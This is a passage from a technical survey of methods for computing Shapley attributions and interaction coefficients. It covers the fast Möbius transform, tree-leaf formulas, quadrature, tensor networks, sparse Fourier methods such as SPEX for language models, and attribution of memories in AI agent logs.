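Once we have the values, computing each coefficient separately from the closed form means combining 3^n of them, or about 3.5 billion for 20 features. A much faster method goes back to Yates in 1937, according to *Breaking the 2^n barrier for 5-coloring and 6-coloring* (2020). It handles one feature at a time:

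1. Write down v(S) for every coalition S.
2. For every set that contains feature 1, subtract the entry for the same set without feature 1.
3. Do the same for feature 2, using the updated entries, and continue until feature n.

The entry for each set T is then m(T). Here is the calculation for the running example:

| Set | v(S) | After feature 1 | After feature 2 | After feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
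| none | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| {1} | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| {2} | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| {3} | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| {1, 2} | 10 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| {1, 3} | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| {2, 3} | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 4 | 1 | −2 | −6 |

After the first pass, the entries for the sets containing feature 1 are its four marginal contributions: 3, 7, 3 and 1. After the second, the entry for {1, 2, 3} is −2, the joint effect of features 1 and 2 when feature 3 is present. After the last pass, the entry for T is the sum of v(S) over all subsets S of T, with each v(S) multiplied by −1 once for every member of T that is not in S, which is the closed form.

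Half of all sets contain a given feature, so each pass takes 2^(n−1) subtractions and the whole transform takes n·2^(n−1), which is 12 for three features and about 10.5 million for 20. *Trimmed Moebius Inversion and Graphs of Bounded Degree* (2008) describes a general version that can also add instead of subtract, which turns the coefficients back into values. Both directions are commonly called the "fast Möbius transform", so in a software library the name could refer to either.

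For 20 features, the transform is more than 300 times faster than the separate sums, but it still needs a million runs of the model. It doesn't speed up computing the attributions, because the original formula also takes n·2^(n−1) subtractions. The transform is useful when we want the coefficients themselves.

### Models with few interactions

If we know that most coefficients are zero, we have far fewer to compute. A model with 100 features and no terms larger than pairs has at most 100 + 4,950 = 5,050 nonzero coefficients besides the constant, whereas an arbitrary game with 100 players can have about 10^30.

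Hu and Wang (2023), in *Computing SHAP Efficiently Using Model Structure Information*, first consider models that we can write as a sum of components, each with only a few features. By linearity, a feature's attribution is the sum of its Shapley values in the components that contain it. Features outside a component are null players in its game, so we can leave them out. A component with five features therefore needs 2^5 = 32 values, however many features the whole model has. If the component is pure, we can divide its value equally among its features without computing all of these values.

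The method works for baselines and marginal averaging, but it fails for conditional averaging because a feature outside a component can carry information about the features inside it.

#### When we know only the order

Sometimes we know the largest possible order but not the components. A sum of decision trees of depth at most four, for example, has no terms of order higher than four. Hu and Wang show that we can then compute exact attributions from very small and very large coalitions alone.

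Let d_s be feature i's average marginal contribution to coalitions with s members. For models of order three or four, solving Hu and Wang's equations gives

φ_i = (7 − n)/12 × (d_0 + d_{n−1}) + (n − 1)/12 × (d_1 + d_{n−2})

With three features, this is the ordinary Shapley formula. A model of order four with 100 features can have more than four million coefficients, but we can compute all its attributions exactly from 10,102 coalition values, without finding the coefficients.

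The formula can give wrong attributions if the assumed order is too low. It gives each member of a term of order k ≥ 3 a share of (7 − k)/12 of the term's value. This share is correct for k = 3 and k = 4, but for k = 10 it is −1/4 instead of 1/10. The weights also grow with the number of features. With 100 features they are −7.75 and 8.25, so small errors in the averages can become large errors in the attribution. For models of unknown order, Hu and Wang suggest raising the assumed order until the attributions stop changing.

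They timed both methods on formulas with 20 features and 10,000 inputs. For comparison, they also estimated the attributions from 25 or 100 random orders of arrival:

| Method | Order 2 | Order 4 | Order 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known components | 0.10 s | 0.21 s | 0.53 s |
| Known order only | 0.08 s | 0.84 s | 5.85 s |
| 25 random orders | 1.14 s | 1.17 s | 1.23 s |
| 100 random orders | 4.61 s | 4.60 s | 5.04 s |

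The first two methods are exact, while sampling random feature orderings is approximate. Each ordering gives a feature either all of a pair term or none of it, so the typical error after 100 orderings is still 5% of the term. Knowing only the model's maximum interaction order no longer saves time once that order reaches six. The test was also favourable, because Hu and Wang wrote the formulas themselves and already knew their components.

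#### Fitting the components

Most trained models don't come as a sum of components, so *PDD-SHAP* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2022) fits one, using a small regression tree for each component up to a chosen order k. To explain a prediction, it evaluates the trees and splits each tree's output equally among the features in its component. The attributions are exact for the fitted sum but approximate for the original model.

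On most of the five datasets tested, the attributions with k = 2 agreed well with estimates from sampling, with an R² (the share of variation that two sets of numbers have in common) of about 0.9 or more. The sampling estimates are not exact Shapley values, so some of the disagreement may come from the sampling.

On California house prices, fitting the pairs and explaining 1,000 predictions was about 40 times faster than the fastest alternative. But the number of components grows quickly. On a superconductor dataset with 82 features, order two requires 3,403 components, and fitting them took longer than one of the sampling methods took to do the entire task. Gevaert and Saeys report no results for order three on this dataset.

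The paper argues that interaction terms with many features matter less because the Shapley formula divides each term by its number of features. Division does shrink each feature's share, but the shares still add up to the whole term, and there are many more possible large terms than small ones. The paper's empirical argument, that real datasets seem to contain few large interactions, is more convincing. The paper also assumes that the features are independent, but its procedure averages over the marginal distribution and subtracts the smaller components, which gives the Möbius coefficients under marginal removal even when features are dependent.

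### One leaf of a decision tree

Decision trees allow exact computation even when their terms are large. A tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about an input until it reaches a leaf, whose number is the output. Consider one leaf with the number c and compare the input with a single baseline. For each feature on the path to the leaf, there are four possibilities:

- The actual value and the baseline value both pass all the path's questions about the feature, so its presence doesn't matter.
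- Only the actual value passes, so the feature must be present.
- Only the baseline value passes, so the feature must be absent.
- Neither value passes, so no coalition reaches the leaf.

Suppose the leaf requires a set R of r features to be present and a set L of l features to be absent. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) describes this as an AND of all these conditions. In presence variables, the leaf's game is

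c × ∏_{i∈R} z_i × ∏_{j∈L} (1 − z_j) = c × Σ_{T⊆L} (−1)^|T| u_{R∪T}

The right-hand side comes from multiplying out the brackets. It contains 2^l unanimity games with alternating signs. There are C(l, k) ways to choose k excluded features, so a required feature gets c times

A(r, l) = Σ_{k=0}^{l} (−1)^k C(l, k) / (r + k)

We can find this sum without computing all its terms. A leaf that excludes feature j equals a leaf that ignores j minus a leaf that requires j, because of the factor 1 − z_j. Therefore

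A(r, l) = A(r, l − 1) − A(r + 1, l − 1)

With no excluded features, the leaf is an ordinary unanimity game and A(r, 0) = 1/r. Applying the rule repeatedly gives

A(r, l) = (r − 1)! l! / (r + l)!

The excluded feature j gets nothing from the leaf that ignores it. In the leaf we subtract, it is one of r + 1 required features, so it gets −c × A(r + 1, l − 1). The two results are:

| Feature | Attribution from the leaf |
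|---|---|
| Each required feature | c × (r − 1)! l! / (r + l)! |
| Each excluded feature | −c × r! (l − 1)! / (r + l)! |

Counting the orders in which the features can arrive confirms these Shapley values. A required feature adds c only if it arrives after the other r − 1 required features and before all l excluded ones, which happens in (r − 1)! l! of the (r + l)! orders. An excluded feature removes c only if it arrives after all the required features and before the other excluded ones.

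For r = 2, l = 1 and c = 1, each required feature gets 1!1!/3! = 1/6 and the excluded one gets −2!0!/3! = −1/3. The expansion u_{1,2} − u_{1,2,3} gives the same values, with 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 for each required feature and −1/3 for the excluded one. The attributions add up to zero because neither the baseline nor the input reaches this leaf. The game 6z_1z_3 − 6z_1z_2z_3, where ESENSC gave every feature zero, is a leaf of this kind with c = 6.

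We add up the contributions of the leaves in each tree, then add up the totals for all the trees in the model. A model with 500 trees of depth six has at most 32,000 leaves, so the complete calculation for one baseline is easy regardless of the number of features. With several baselines, we average the results.

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) extends the leaf formula to groups of features. It replaces the 1/(r + k) in the sum with the weight that an interaction index gives to a term of that size. Computing each group's score then takes time proportional to the number of nodes in the tree. An earlier method, based on Fourier coefficients, could take time proportional to 4^d for a tree of depth d, which is about a million for depth ten. A leaf contributes to a group's score only if all the group's features are on the path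 to that leaf, so a path with ten features affects at most 45 pairs.

### Presence as a probability

The equal shares and the factorials in the leaf formula both follow from the multilinear extension. Suppose each feature arrives independently at a uniformly random time between 0 and 1, so that all orders of arrival are equally likely. If feature i arrives at time t, each other feature has already arrived with probability t.

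Because the polynomial f(z) contains no powers of z_i, its derivative with respect to z_i is the change when feature i goes from absent to present. Setting all the other presence variables to t gives feature i's expected marginal contribution at time t, and averaging over the arrival time gives its Shapley value:

φ_i = ∫_0^1 ∂f/∂z_i (t, …, t) dt

Now take a single term m(T) ∏ z_j with k features. Its derivative with respect to one member leaves the other k − 1 variables, so

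φ_i = m(T) ∫_0^1 t^(k−1) dt = m(T)/k

For feature 2 in the running example, the derivative is 1 + 4t − 6t², and its integral is 1 + 2 − 2 = 1. For a required feature in the tree leaf, the integrand is c × t^(r−1)(1 − t)^l, since the other required features must be present and the excluded ones absent. Evaluating the derivative at t = 1/2 instead of integrating it gives the Banzhaf value.

The integral is most useful when we can evaluate the polynomial without listing its terms. For the 20-feature parity game, the derivative is (1 − 2t)^19. Its positive and negative halves cancel, so every feature again gets a Shapley value of zero.

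### Product games

A product game has one factor for each feature, which is u_j if the feature is present and w_j if it is absent. The value of a coalition is the product of all n factors. This game usually has 2^n nonzero coefficients, but its Shapley values need only a one-dimensional integral:

φ_i = (u_i − w_i) ∫_0^1 ∏_{j≠i} ((1 − t)w_j + t u_j) dt

*QuadraSHAP* (2026) derives this formula and applies it to models that are sums of such products. The integrand is a polynomial of degree at most n − 1, so Gauss-Legendre quadrature integrates it exactly by taking a weighted sum of its values at ⌈n/2⌉ points (n/2 rounded up). Any game with three features needs only two points, t ≈ 0.211 and t ≈ 0.789. For feature 2 in the running example, the polynomial 1 + 4t − 6t² is about 1.577 at the first point and 0.423 at the second, and their average is the integral, 1.

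At each point, we can share most of the multiplication among the features, so computing all n attributions takes on the order of n² operations. Most of the points are irrational, so a computer's answer is exact only up to rounding.

In *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified O(n^2) Computation of Shapley Vectors*, Wei and Wei reduce the work further for their network of devices, where device i participates with probability p_i. Its Shapley value is

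φ_i = p_i ∫_0^1 ∏_{j≠i} (1 − p_j t) dt

For two devices with probability 1/2, this gives 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8, which equals the single term, 1/2, plus half the pair term, −1/4. The difference between two devices' values has a simple form because p_i(1 − p_1t) − p_1(1 − p_it) = p_i − p_1. We can therefore compute φ_1 exactly and estimate the other values from it, with a guaranteed bound on the error.

Wei and Wei compared methods on a network of 100 devices:

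| Method | Operations | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| One exact value, the others estimated from it | 18,000 | below 0.00000034 |
| 100,000 random orders | 40 million | 0.00079 |

Most of the large advantage over sampling comes from using the product form. Computing every value exactly would take only about 30,000 operations, and the estimates save less than half of those. The estimates matter more for larger networks or when the calculation is repeated many times. For games with up to 10,000 features, Wei and Wei report that *QuadraSHAP* needed only a few hundred points in their experiments, because the error shrinks quickly as the number of points increases.

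Trees also produce product games under another common removal rule, called path-dependent. When a tree splits on an absent feature, the calculation follows both branches and weights each by the share of training examples that took it. A leaf's value is then a product with one factor for each feature on its path. With six features on the path, three quadrature points are enough for an exact result. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) uses quadrature for this rule and for interaction scores, and XGBoost now includes its code.

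### Tensor networks

A tensor network is like a product game with small tables of numbers in place of single factors. In the simplest arrangement, a chain, each feature has a matrix that depends on its presence variable, and multiplying the matrices gives the value of the game. Even 2 × 2 matrices can represent sums, which a single product can't:

| First matrix | Second matrix | Product |
|---|---|---|
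| (1, az_1; 0, 1) | (1, bz_2; 0, 1) | (1, az_1 + bz_2; 0, 1) |

A semicolon separates the rows of each matrix. The top right entry of the product is the additive game az_1 + bz_2. Larger matrices can represent more complicated games, but an arbitrary game needs matrices whose size grows exponentially with n, so the method helps only when small matrices are enough.

*Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2026) uses this form in a method called TN-SHAP. The method evaluates the network with feature i present and with it absent, at n settings of a variable t that scales the other features. The difference is a polynomial in t, and its coefficients are the totals of feature i's marginal contributions to coalitions of each size. The method solves for these coefficients and multiplies each by its Shapley weight.

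This takes 2n evaluations for one feature and 2n² for all of them. If χ measures the size of the tables, one feature takes on the order of n × poly(χ) + n² operations, where poly(χ) is a polynomial in χ. The result is exact for the network. For other models, Heidari and colleagues first fit a network to the model's outputs near the input. If the network's coalition values are all within ε of the model's, each attribution is within 2ε of the correct one, because it is an average of differences between two coalition values.

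On artificial functions with 50 features, TN-SHAP took 19.7 milliseconds per input after fitting, compared with 447.3 for a sampling method, KernelSHAP-IQ. A test on a neural network trained on diabetes data was harder. Here is how closely the scores matched the exact ones, measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of scores are proportional:

| Size of group | TN-SHAP | KernelSHAP-IQ, 1,000 model runs |
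|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.994 | 0.980 |
| 2 | 0.637 | 0.633 |
| 3 | 0.143 | 0.175 |

The single-feature attributions are very accurate, but the scores for triples are almost unrelated to the correct ones. Computing the single-feature attributions takes 2.8 milliseconds, or 68.2 milliseconds including each input's share of the fitting time. KernelSHAP-IQ takes 87.5 milliseconds with 100 model runs and reaches a similarity of 0.990, so the practical difference for single features is small.

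#### Networks that follow a graph

Some inputs have a structure that suggests how to link the tables. In a molecule, for example, the players can be atoms, with links between atoms that share a chemical bond. *TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) uses a network with the same links as the input graph. This works well if distant parts of the graph interact mainly through the parts between them.

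They use the integral of the multilinear extension directly. After finding the coefficients of the derivative along (t, …, t), they divide the coefficient of t^k by k + 1. The cost of all the attributions, together with the pair scores for linked nodes, is on the order of

m × |V| × χ^(τ+1)

where m is the number of points t, |V| is the number of nodes and τ is the graph's treewidth. Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree. It is 1 for a tree and small for many molecules, but for a densely connected graph the cost can still grow exponentially.

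On two collections of molecules with up to 20 atoms, the average cosine similarity with the exact values was above 0.99 for single atoms and about 0.96 to 0.97 for pairs. Fitting the network is again the expensive part. For 20 molecules, Heidari and Rabusseau compared the total time with GraphSHAP-IQ, a method for graph neural networks that needs no fitting:

| Queries per molecule | TN-SHAP-G | GraphSHAP-IQ |
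|---|---|---|
| 1 | 197.8 s | 11.6 s |
| 20 | 237.8 s | 231.6 s |
| 50 | 301.1 s | 579.1 s |

They report that TN-SHAP-G becomes faster after five queries with a quicker fit that takes about four seconds on a graphics processor. But all the queries concern the same molecule, whose attributions don't change between queries. Someone who wants a single set of attributions for each of many molecules would have to fit a new network for each one, so GraphSHAP-IQ is the better choice if it supports their model.

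## Estimating the coefficients of a black-box model

The exact methods for trees, product games and tensor networks rely on knowing how a model is built. For a language model with hundreds of input words, we usually don't know this and can only run the model on some of the coalitions. How well this works depends on how large the terms are and whether we want the terms themselves or only the attributions.

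### Noise in coefficients and in attributions

Suppose we can measure every coalition value, but each measurement has an independent random error with variance σ², for example because the model's answers vary from run to run.

The closed form for m(T) adds or subtracts each of 2^|T| values once. If the errors in these values are independent and each has variance σ², the variances add regardless of sign, so m(T) has variance 2^|T|σ². For a term with ten features this is 1,024σ², so the typical error is 32 times as large as the error in a single value.

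In the Shapley formula, each marginal contribution has a variance of 2σ², and no coalition value appears in two of them. A coalition with s members has the weight 1/(n × C(n − 1, s)), and there are C(n − 1, s) such coalitions. Squaring the weights and adding up gives

Var(φ_i) = 2σ²/n² × Σ_{s=0}^{n−1} 1/C(n − 1, s)

For ten features the sum is about 2.32, so the variance is about 0.046σ². Adding features makes the attributions more precise and the largest coefficient less so:

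| Features | Variance of the largest term's coefficient | Variance of a Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8σ² | 0.56σ² |
| 10 | 1,024σ² | 0.046σ² |
| 20 | 1,048,576σ² | 0.011σ² |

This may look impossible, because φ_i is a weighted sum of those same coefficients. The explanation is that their errors cancel. With two features, let e_S be the error in v(S). The error in m({1}) is e_1 − e_∅, and the error in m({1, 2}) is e_12 − e_1 − e_2 + e_∅. Adding half of the second to the first gives the error in φ_1:

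(e_12 + e_1 − e_2 − e_∅)/2

Its variance is σ². If the errors in the two coefficients were independent, it would be 2σ² + 4σ²/4 = 3σ².

The cancellation is much stronger with ten features. Take a coalition S of five features that includes i. The error in v(S) enters the coefficients of all 32 sets that contain S, with alternating signs, and its total weight in φ_i is

1/5 − 5/6 + 10/7 − 10/8 + 5/9 − 1/10 = 1/1260

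This is the alternating sum from the tree-leaf formula. If the errors in the coefficients were independent, the variance of φ_i would be about 943σ², roughly 20,000 times its actual value.

Deleting the least certain terms from a noisy expansion before adding up the shares can therefore make the attributions worse. In the two-feature case, dropping the pair term leaves only m({1}) as the attribution to feature 1, which raises its variance from σ² to 2σ². It also biases the attribution if the true pair term is not zero.

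### Finding a few large terms

With 300 words, we can't measure every coalition. But if only K coefficients are nonzero, we only need to find those K values and the sets they belong to. Kang, Erginbas and colleagues showed in *Learning to Understand* (2024) how to find both without trying every set.

The method first treats each group of features as a single player. In the running example, let group A contain features 1 and 2, and group B contain feature 3. The value of this smaller game is 2 with no group, 10 with A, 2 with B and 4 with both. The coefficient of {A, B} is 4 − 10 − 2 + 2 = −6. This equals the sum of the original coefficients of the sets with members in both groups, {1, 3}, {2, 3} and {1, 2, 3}.

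To find out which set the −6 belongs to, we repeat the four measurements with one feature kept absent. Without feature 1, the values are 2, 3, 2 and 3, and the coefficient becomes 3 − 3 − 2 + 2 = 0. It is also 0 when feature 2 or feature 3 is absent instead, so if the −6 comes from a single set, that set contains all three features.

With many features, we can remove several at a time, because the term disappears if any of its features is missing. Group testing uses the same idea. Robert Dorfman proposed it for screening soldiers for syphilis by mixing several blood samples and testing the people individually only if the mixture was positive.

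Two large coefficients can fall into the same sum in some groupings and into different sums in others. Once we know one coefficient, we can subtract it from every sum that includes it. This often leaves another coefficient on its own in a sum, and we can repeat the process.

The number of queries grows in proportion to K × n, or to K × t × log n if no term has more than t features. These guarantees hold in the limit of many features, and the proofs assume that the nonzero coefficients belong to randomly chosen sets of features. Real interactions probably cluster around a few important features, although Kang and colleagues argue that a method could exploit this additional structure.

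The larger difficulty is noise. Even if a model always gives the same answer to the same input, thousands of tiny coefficients we want to ignore act like measurement error. The 2024 paper includes a version of its algorithm designed to tolerate some noise, but *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the algorithm fails in practice because the Möbius basis amplifies noise. *SPEX* uses a different basis.

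### The Fourier basis

The Fourier basis for games consists of parity functions, one for each set T. The function for T is 1 if an even number of T's members are present and −1 if an odd number are. Every value function is a unique weighted sum of them:

v(S) = Σ_T F(T) × (−1)^|S∩T|, where F(T) = 1/2^n × Σ_S (−1)^|S∩T| v(S)

Each Fourier coefficient is an average over all 2^n values with changing signs, so its variance is only σ²/2^n, whatever the size of T.

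Whether a function is sparse can depend on the basis. The parity game has two nonzero Fourier coefficients, but in the Möbius basis every non-empty set has a nonzero coefficient. An AND of n features has a single nonzero Möbius coefficient, but all 2^n of its Fourier coefficients are nonzero, each with magnitude 1/2^n. The difference is small if every term involves only a few features, since an AND of three features has only eight nonzero Fourier coefficients no matter how many other features the model uses.

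To convert a Fourier expansion, we write the parity function of T as the product of 1 − 2z_j over the members of T. Multiplying out the brackets and collecting the terms for one set R gives

m(R) = (−2)^|R| × Σ_{T⊇R} F(T)

For the Shapley values we don't need to multiply anything out. The parity function of T is 1 minus twice the parity game on T, in which each member gets 1/|T| if |T| is odd and 0 if it is even. Each member's share of the parity function is therefore −2/|T| or 0, which gives

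φ_i = −2 × Σ F(T)/|T|

where the sum runs over the sets T that contain i and have an odd number of members. (The summary table in the SPEX paper omits the factor −2, but the derivation in its appendix includes it.)

For the running example, the Fourier coefficients are:

| Set | F(T) |
|---|---|
| none | 4.25 |
| {1} | −1.75 |
| {2} | −0.75 |
| {3} | 0.75 |
| {1, 2} | 0.25 |
| {1, 3} | −0.75 |
| {2, 3} | −0.75 |
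| {1, 2, 3} | 0.75 |

Feature 1 gets −2 × (−1.75 + 0.75/3) = 3, as before. The three pair coefficients do not affect any attribution. We also get m({1, 2, 3}) = −8 × 0.75 = −6.

Changing the basis doesn't reduce the noise by itself. If we measure all the values of a ten-feature game and compute m({1, 2}) from the Fourier coefficients, its variance is again 4σ², because the conversion adds up 256 coefficients and multiplies the sum by 4. But if only three of the 256 are nonzero and we know which ones, setting the others to zero reduces the variance to 3 × 16 × σ²/1,024, or about 0.047σ². This reduction comes from sparsity, and the Fourier basis helps by making the large coefficients easier to find.

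### SPEX

SPEX (Spectral Explainer) finds the large Fourier coefficients with a version of the grouping method. It combines the features so that each sum contains many coefficients, then looks for sums in which a single large coefficient dominates.

To identify the set T behind such a coefficient, SPEX switches some features, making the present ones absent and the absent ones present. The coefficient changes sign only if T contains an odd number of the switched features. Repeating this with different selections produces a pattern of signs that identifies T. Smaller coefficients in the same sum can reverse some of the signs, so SPEX takes its selections from an error-correcting code, which allows it to recover T despite some wrong signs. In the experiments, the basic decoder can always recover T if the number of features in T plus the number of wrong signs is at most five.

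Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three tasks. In the first, a small language model, DistilBERT, classified film reviews, and the features were words. In the other two, a Llama model with three billion parameters answered questions, either about several Wikipedia articles (HotpotQA, where the features were sentences) or about a paragraph that required counting or arithmetic (DROP, where they were words). They then measured how well each explanation predicted the model's output for 10,000 new random coalitions. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always predicting the average:

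| Input | SPEX | Best additive method | Best interaction index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Review, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Review, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | too slow |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | too slow |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.44 | too slow |

SPEX still works on inputs that are too long for other methods to list every pair or triple of features. It needs about 31,000 queries for 100 features and 43,000 for 1,000, so ten times as many features require less than 40% more queries. SPEX has no clear advantage on short inputs, where other methods can list them all.

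SHAP did badly on this test, with an R² of −17 for the longest reviews. Kang and colleagues point out that Shapley values are meant to add up to the right total, not to predict the output of random coalitions. The test is also weak evidence of the accuracy of Shapley values that we compute from a SPEX expansion. If each of 1,000 words is present with probability 1/2, a coalition almost always has between 450 and 550 words. The Shapley formula gives every coalition size the same total weight, so about 90% of the weight is on sizes that the test rarely includes.

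In one case study, Kang and colleagues checked a SPEX explanation by changing the input. They gave models a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The Llama model answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the last sentence, which says that pulling the lever may cause physical strain. Deleting that sentence raised the accuracy to 20.8%, even though the sentence gives a reason not to pull the lever.

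### Fitting trees to the model's answers

Tens of thousands of queries for one explanation is too many for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number about tenfold at the same accuracy. The method runs the language model on random coalitions, fits boosted decision trees that predict the model's output from the presence variables, and calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients. About 200 coefficients are enough to preserve the fit's accuracy.

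The tests covered reviews and DROP paragraphs of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA questions with 64 to 128 sentences, and image-caption pairs with 60 to 85 features. For a review of 256 words, the budgets ranged from 4,096 to 16,384 queries. On average across the datasets, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than LASSO, a regression method that fits a sparse additive model. LASSO stopped improving as the number of queries grew, which suggests that its remaining error came from interactions. ProxySPEX was about three times as fast as SPEX on reviews and five times as fast on image-caption pairs, counting both the queries and the running time.

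Butler and colleagues say trees work well here because the interactions are hierarchical, meaning that if a set has a large Fourier coefficient, so do most of the sets we get by removing one member. This was true more than 80% of the time for 20 reviews and for 20 image-caption pairs.

This pattern may be weaker evidence about language models than it seems, because a single AND already produces it. The Fourier coefficients of an AND are equally large for all subsets of its members, so any function made of a few ANDs will look hierarchical in this basis. The pattern is still useful for choosing a method. When Butler and colleagues built an artificial function from ten parity functions of five features each, with no smaller terms for the trees to build on, the trees did poorly.

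Butler and colleagues also used ProxySPEX to decide which attention heads to remove from a Llama model. They treated the 96 heads in three layers as players and measured the model's accuracy with 5,000 random subsets. Pruning with ProxySPEX gave more accurate models than pruning with LASSO or taking the best of 5,000 random choices. However, the test set had only 111 history questions, so small differences could be due to chance.

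#### Correcting the trees

The coefficients that ProxySPEX reports are those of the trees, and they are wrong wherever the trees differ from the model. Thies and colleagues correct for this in a method called ProxySHAP. By linearity,

φ(v) = φ(proxy) + φ(v − proxy)

They compute the first part exactly with their extension of the tree-leaf formula. They estimate the second part from the differences between the model's output and the trees' prediction at each sampled coalition. If the trees fit well, these differences are small, and so are the random errors in the estimate. The result would be exact if the sample included all 2^n coalitions.

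The correction is more reliable for single features than for groups. With n features and M sampled coalitions, the upper bound on its variance scales as (log n)/M for single features and n^(k−1)/M for groups of k features. For triples among 100 features, n^(k−1) is 10,000, so M has to be much larger than 10,000 to keep the bound small. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for games with fewer than 30 features. The bounds apply when the correction and the tree fitting use separate samples. But ProxySHAP uses the same coalitions for both, which Thies and colleagues found worked better in their experiments.

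ProxySHAP's squared error was often several orders of magnitude lower than that of ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ in tests on 54 datasets of tables, images, text and molecules. Many of the models for tabular data were boosted trees, which could favour a tree-based method such as ProxySHAP, but it kept its advantage on other kinds of model. It also ran with more than 1,000 features.

The correction didn't always help. Thies and colleagues tested the methods on CLIP, a model that compares images with captions, using 200 image-caption pairs with 60 to 72 features each. ProxySHAP did better than ProxySPEX and the original regression method, but adding the correction made it about ten times slower without improving the result.

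### How sparse are real models?

All these methods except the correction step work well only if a short expansion describes the model. The most direct evidence comes from small inputs, where researchers can compute every coefficient. Kang and colleagues did this in 2024 for a breast cancer classifier and two BERT models, one that classified the sentiment of sentences and one that answered multiple-choice questions. Each model had about 20 features and therefore about a million Möbius coefficients, of which a few thousand were enough to bring R² close to 1.

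The evidence is weaker for long inputs. For the longest film reviews, SPEX used only 82 coefficients on average, fewer than the number of words. But these coefficients explained only 71% of the variation, and we can't tell whether the rest comes from a few terms that SPEX missed or from very many tiny ones.

Quanshi Zhang and his co-authors claim more broadly that trained deep networks encode a small number of interactions. Butler and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Ren, Gao, Shen and Zhang as showing that transformers have sparse expansions. Li and Zhang proposed in 2023 to use OR interactions as well as AND interactions. An OR of 20 features then counts as one interaction instead of more than a million AND interactions.

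Including ORs makes explanations shorter, but the expansion is no longer unique. With ten features there are 1,023 possible ANDs and another 1,013 ORs of two or more features, but only 1,023 differences from the baseline to explain. For example, the additive function z_1 + z_2 is also the sum of "1 and 2" and "1 or 2". Both descriptions have two terms, but the second consists entirely of interactions. So a short AND-OR description of a network's outputs doesn't show that the network encodes those particular interactions. Showing that would require evidence about its internal workings.

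A model can also be simple without being sparse in either basis. If v is the product of (1 + z_i) over all n features, every Möbius coefficient is 1 and every Fourier coefficient is nonzero, but n small factors describe the function. Tensor networks exploit this structure, and Heidari and Rabusseau report accurate attributions on molecules with as few as 50 model evaluations.

### Data that cannot settle the attributions

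So far, we have assumed that we can run the model on any coalition. Sometimes we only have a record of coalitions that someone else chose, and then we may be unable to determine the attributions, however long the record is.

Behnam studies this problem for AI agents that store memories and retrieve some of them to answer each query. The memories are the players, and the value of a coalition is the probability that the agent succeeds with those memories. Many agents always retrieve the same number of memories, k, so their logs contain only coalitions of size k.

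Suppose an agent has four memories and always retrieves two. Here are two additive games that could describe it:

| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate with no memories | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Value of memory 1 | 0.1 | −0.05 |
| Value of memory 2 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Value of memory 3 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Value of memory 4 | 0 | −0.15 |

Both games predict the same success rate for every pair of memories. For memories 1 and 2, for example, it is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.5 in the first game and 0.5 − 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.5 in the second. But memory 1 is helpful in the first game and harmful in the second. The predicted success rates also differ if the agent retrieved all four memories: 0.8 in the first game and 0.5 in the second.

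Because every observed coalition has k members, we can add any number s to the main effect of every memory and subtract ks from the constant without changing the predictions for those coalitions. But every Shapley value changes by s. Success rates must lie between 0 and 1, which limits the size of s, but if all the rates are strictly between 0 and 1, some nonzero values of s still fit. A longer log doesn't help determine s, because every new entry also has k members.

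If the game is additive, a log that covers every pair at least determines the differences between memories. In the example, memory 2 is worth 0.1 more than memory 1 in both games. If the game can have pair terms, the log may not determine these differences. We can add s to every pair term that includes memory 1 and subtract (k − 1)s from memory 1's main effect. Whenever the agent retrieves memory 1, it also retrieves k − 1 others, so the changes cancel again. With 100 memories and k = 5, the Shapley value of memory 1 changes by 99s/2 − 4s = 45.5s, while every other memory's changes by only s/2.

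Standard regression software doesn't warn the user when many solutions fit the log equally well. Ridge regression, for example, returns a definite value for every memory because its penalty on large coefficients selects one of those solutions.

The remedy is to observe coalitions of other sizes. In the example, retrieving memory 1 alone would succeed 30% of the time in the first game and 45% in the second. If the game has terms of up to d memories, the log must include coalitions of at least d + 1 different sizes to determine all the coefficients. But different sizes may not be enough. If the agent always retrieves two memories together, an additive model can determine at most the sum of their values. And if each question has its own set of memories and the agent answers it once, the log can determine the value of at most one memory per question.

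Behnam checked 14 standard memory benchmarks in 55 configurations and found that none determined the value of any memory. He proposes a method, LEDGER, that reports a value only if the log determines it. For future logs, LEDGER varies the number of memories and fills part of each retrieval with relevant ones that the agent has rarely used. On a version of HotpotQA in which all questions share one store, this raised the proportion of memories with a determined value from 0.1% to 79.7%. Accuracy fell by 2.6 percentage points on that version of HotpotQA and rose by 2.7 on another benchmark, LoCoMo.

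Even when the data determine a value, it can be wrong if the choice of memories is related to the difficulty of the question. LEDGER's confidence intervals assume that the errors average zero for each set of retrieved memories. If the agent retrieves a certain memory mainly for easy questions, this assumption fails and the memory gets credit for the questions being easy. Choosing some memories at random would reduce this problem, because the agent would also retrieve that memory for harder questions.
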